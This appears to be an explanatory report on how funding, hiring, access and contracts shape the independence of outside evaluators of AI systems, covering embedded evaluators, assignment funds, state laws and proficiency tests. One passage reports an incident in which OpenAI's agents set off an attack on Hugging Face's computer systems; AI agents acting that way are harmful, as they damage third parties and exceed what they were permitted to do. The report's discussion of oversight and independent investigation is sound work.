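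AI companies have since become more important donors. Harmonic first donated in February 2026, and in July Amazon's automated reasoning group announced the largest single donation in the organisation's history. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect, works for Amazon Web Services. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, and an Anthropic employee announced the Riemann proof that Lean's developers endorsed.

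None of this is a good reason to doubt that proof, since anyone can check it without relying on Lean's developers. Money has more influence on what the developers work on next. For example, a company might pay for features that help its own models write proofs faster, while nobody pays people to check the library's definitions in a field the company doesn't need. Mathematicians would then have a reliable kernel but fewer statements that specialists had examined.

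### Where the experts and computers are

Companies now employ many of the people with the skills to check AI systems and own much of the equipment needed to do it. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated, from a dataset covering only some of the world's AI supercomputers, that companies' share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

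There seems to be no public count of how many mathematicians AI developers hired in 2026, but examples are easy to find, including Alpöge at Anthropic and Bubeck at OpenAI. Hiring also affects people who don't take a job. A postdoctoral researcher who may apply to a developer next year has a reason to be careful about accusing it of overstating a result.

In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities cannot compete with companies in building the most advanced systems and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and keeping it open to challenge. Tenure helps because it lets a professor criticise a company without losing her salary. But she may still need access to the company's model and enough computing power to test it.

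*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African projects that evaluated AI. Some designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding and model access the tests needed, and none of these was more than partly independent. The paper also describes an international test of AI agents. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and prepared data in Kiswahili, but Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. The Kenyan researchers were credited as co-authors, but this does not show that they could have repeated the test if they had doubted its result.

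Free computing power can influence researchers even if no one censors them. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on a company's equipment feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. Twelve projects are too few to show how common this is. But a grant that the provider cannot withdraw leaves a tester freer than credits that the developer can cancel.

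### Evaluators who need permission

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside a developer that tests the developer's systems or claims. Developers say they want such tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says these tests help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. But an evaluator can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

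NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five working days with its Astra model before release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. The shorter time limited what SecureBio could find, even if nobody altered its findings.

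Refusing fees removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on AI companies. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a prominent non-profit evaluator, says it takes no payment from these companies apart from free use of their products and computing. It disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them. It also shares a building with some of the companies' staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

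METR has nevertheless published unwelcome conclusions. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review, so an evaluator can depend on a developer for information and still disagree with it publicly. This one case does not show how often other evaluators withhold criticism.

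A developer can also avoid an evaluator. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British government institute in September. The institute was publicly funded and so financially independent of Anthropic, but it could not require Anthropic to let it test the model.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

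In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding evaluators, who are outside staff working inside the companies with access similar to employees'. This could solve some of SecureBio's problems, because the evaluators would not have to wait for a few days of access before each release. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies. A critical report could therefore put that relationship at risk as well as the evaluation contract.

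Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators editorial freedom. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that both were still seeking strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Anthropic said that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

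Readers can need information that is a trade secret. For example, nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing the number of attempts behind a discovery, but that number may reveal how much computing power a developer has. Developers also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make those evaluators more dependent on a single client.

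METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, described how such pressure works after investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents set off an attack on the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that, when drafting and editing, they had considered that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after the next incident.

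Employees may also be reluctant to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but other employees might become more cautious either way.

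### Paying without choosing

Credit ratings show what can happen when an organisation chooses who judges it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can get an inflated score even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators mark a system out of 100. Their marks are right on average, but some are consistently stricter than others, with a standard deviation of five points between evaluators. A developer that knows which evaluator is most lenient and hires it can expect a score about six points higher than a randomly chosen evaluator would give.

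Kalkar and colleagues propose to prevent this with independent verification organisations, which would be licensed to test AI systems against set requirements. Developers would have to pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator would assign an evaluator to each system. A company could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. The fund would pay for completed work, with no bonus for a favourable verdict or for finding more faults.

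They compare several existing ways to separate money from judgement:

| Arrangement | Who pays | What limits the payer's influence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| British reviews of financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator can appoint the reviewer | The firm sometimes makes the appointment |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about online content | Meta | A trust holds the money and the members' contracts | The trust relies on Meta for further funding |
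| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the motor industry | Separate committees review the research | It needs continued support from both |
| Proposed fund for AI evaluations | AI companies, by law | An administrator assigns the evaluators | The necessary institutions do not yet exist |

The proposal has some support from developers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't pick the most lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since they work for organisations that evaluate AI and might receive money from such a fund.

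Assigning evaluators also takes time. If the administrator has to collect bids, check for conflicts of interest and hear objections, the developer may have replaced the model before the evaluation is finished. The administrator would also become an obvious target for lobbying. Choosing evaluators at random helps only if enough of them are competent.

Several US states have passed laws on independent verification. California's law, from September 2026, lets organisations apply for official recognition as verifiers but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five such organisations. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits by auditors who are financially independent of them. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by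 comparing AI with aircraft, where the manufacturer does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly.

The Illinois law and the federal bill concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. An evaluator under them would have little reason to check how a chatbot answers questions about an irregular heartbeat, or whether a developer has hidden its failed attempts at a theorem. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluations to cover ordinary uses as well. This would make the evaluations more useful to the public, but require many more evaluators and people who know medicine, teaching and other subjects.

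### Public evaluators, legal protection and open models

Governments could employ the checkers, who would then depend on politicians instead of having to win business from developers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a report that US officials told the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented an executive order. Its staff could keep testing models, but outsiders would not learn the results.

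Public auditors can also struggle to get information from private companies. In Michigan, the state's auditor examined an automated system for unemployment benefits, but the agency that ran it relied on its outside developer for data and did not give the auditor complete and timely records. A law that creates an auditor therefore also has to give the auditor a right to the evidence.

Legal protection would help people who test systems without an invitation. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that some have called for a "safe harbour" to protect them. A safe harbour would cost much less than a new agency, but it would not give anyone access to an unreleased model. The rules would also have to distinguish researchers from attackers, even though someone testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon types much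 the same questions as someone who wants to make one.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so researchers don't need permission to test one. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Scientists can modify open models and examine them more freely than closed ones, and a developer cannot withdraw a copy after a critical paper. However, criminals can use and modify them too. Tests on an open model are also weak evidence of how often a different company's closed model is wrong, and researchers still need computers to run them. Tech Policy Press similarly says that outside audits are often limited because companies control the necessary data and computing power.

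### Skill, access and distance

The main objection to separating checkers completely from developers is that the checkers may be unable to do the job. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. The Hugging Face investigation supports his point, because METR and Redwood Research needed repeated visits and enough technical knowledge to notice that records were missing.

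The objection is strong when the difference in skill is large. Suppose an expert with ties to a developer finds 80% of a system's serious faults but leaves a quarter of those she found out of her report. She still reports 60% of the serious faults. An outsider with no ties who finds 40% and reports every one is less useful, despite being more honest. The outsider would be the better choice only if the expert left out more than half of what she found.

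Developers could also give both of them access. If they worked separately and their chances of finding a given fault were independent, together they would report 76% of the faults. The figure would be lower if they tended to miss the same faults, as people with similar training often do. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff already share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. A nurse or a security engineer from another industry might therefore add more than a second former employee of an AI company would.

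The objection does not justify every tie, either. An expert can have worked for a developer without owning its shares, and an evaluator can work inside a company without selling it consulting services. US law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI evaluators would cost some firms business but would not deprive them of knowledge they need.

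Organisers could also test directly whether evaluators can find faults and are willing to report them. Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing such tests into AI evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which cases are tests. An organiser could plant known faults in a system and compare the evaluator's private notes with its published report. If the faults are missing from the notes, the evaluator needs better methods or more time. If they are in the notes but not in the report, the organiser should find out who had them removed.
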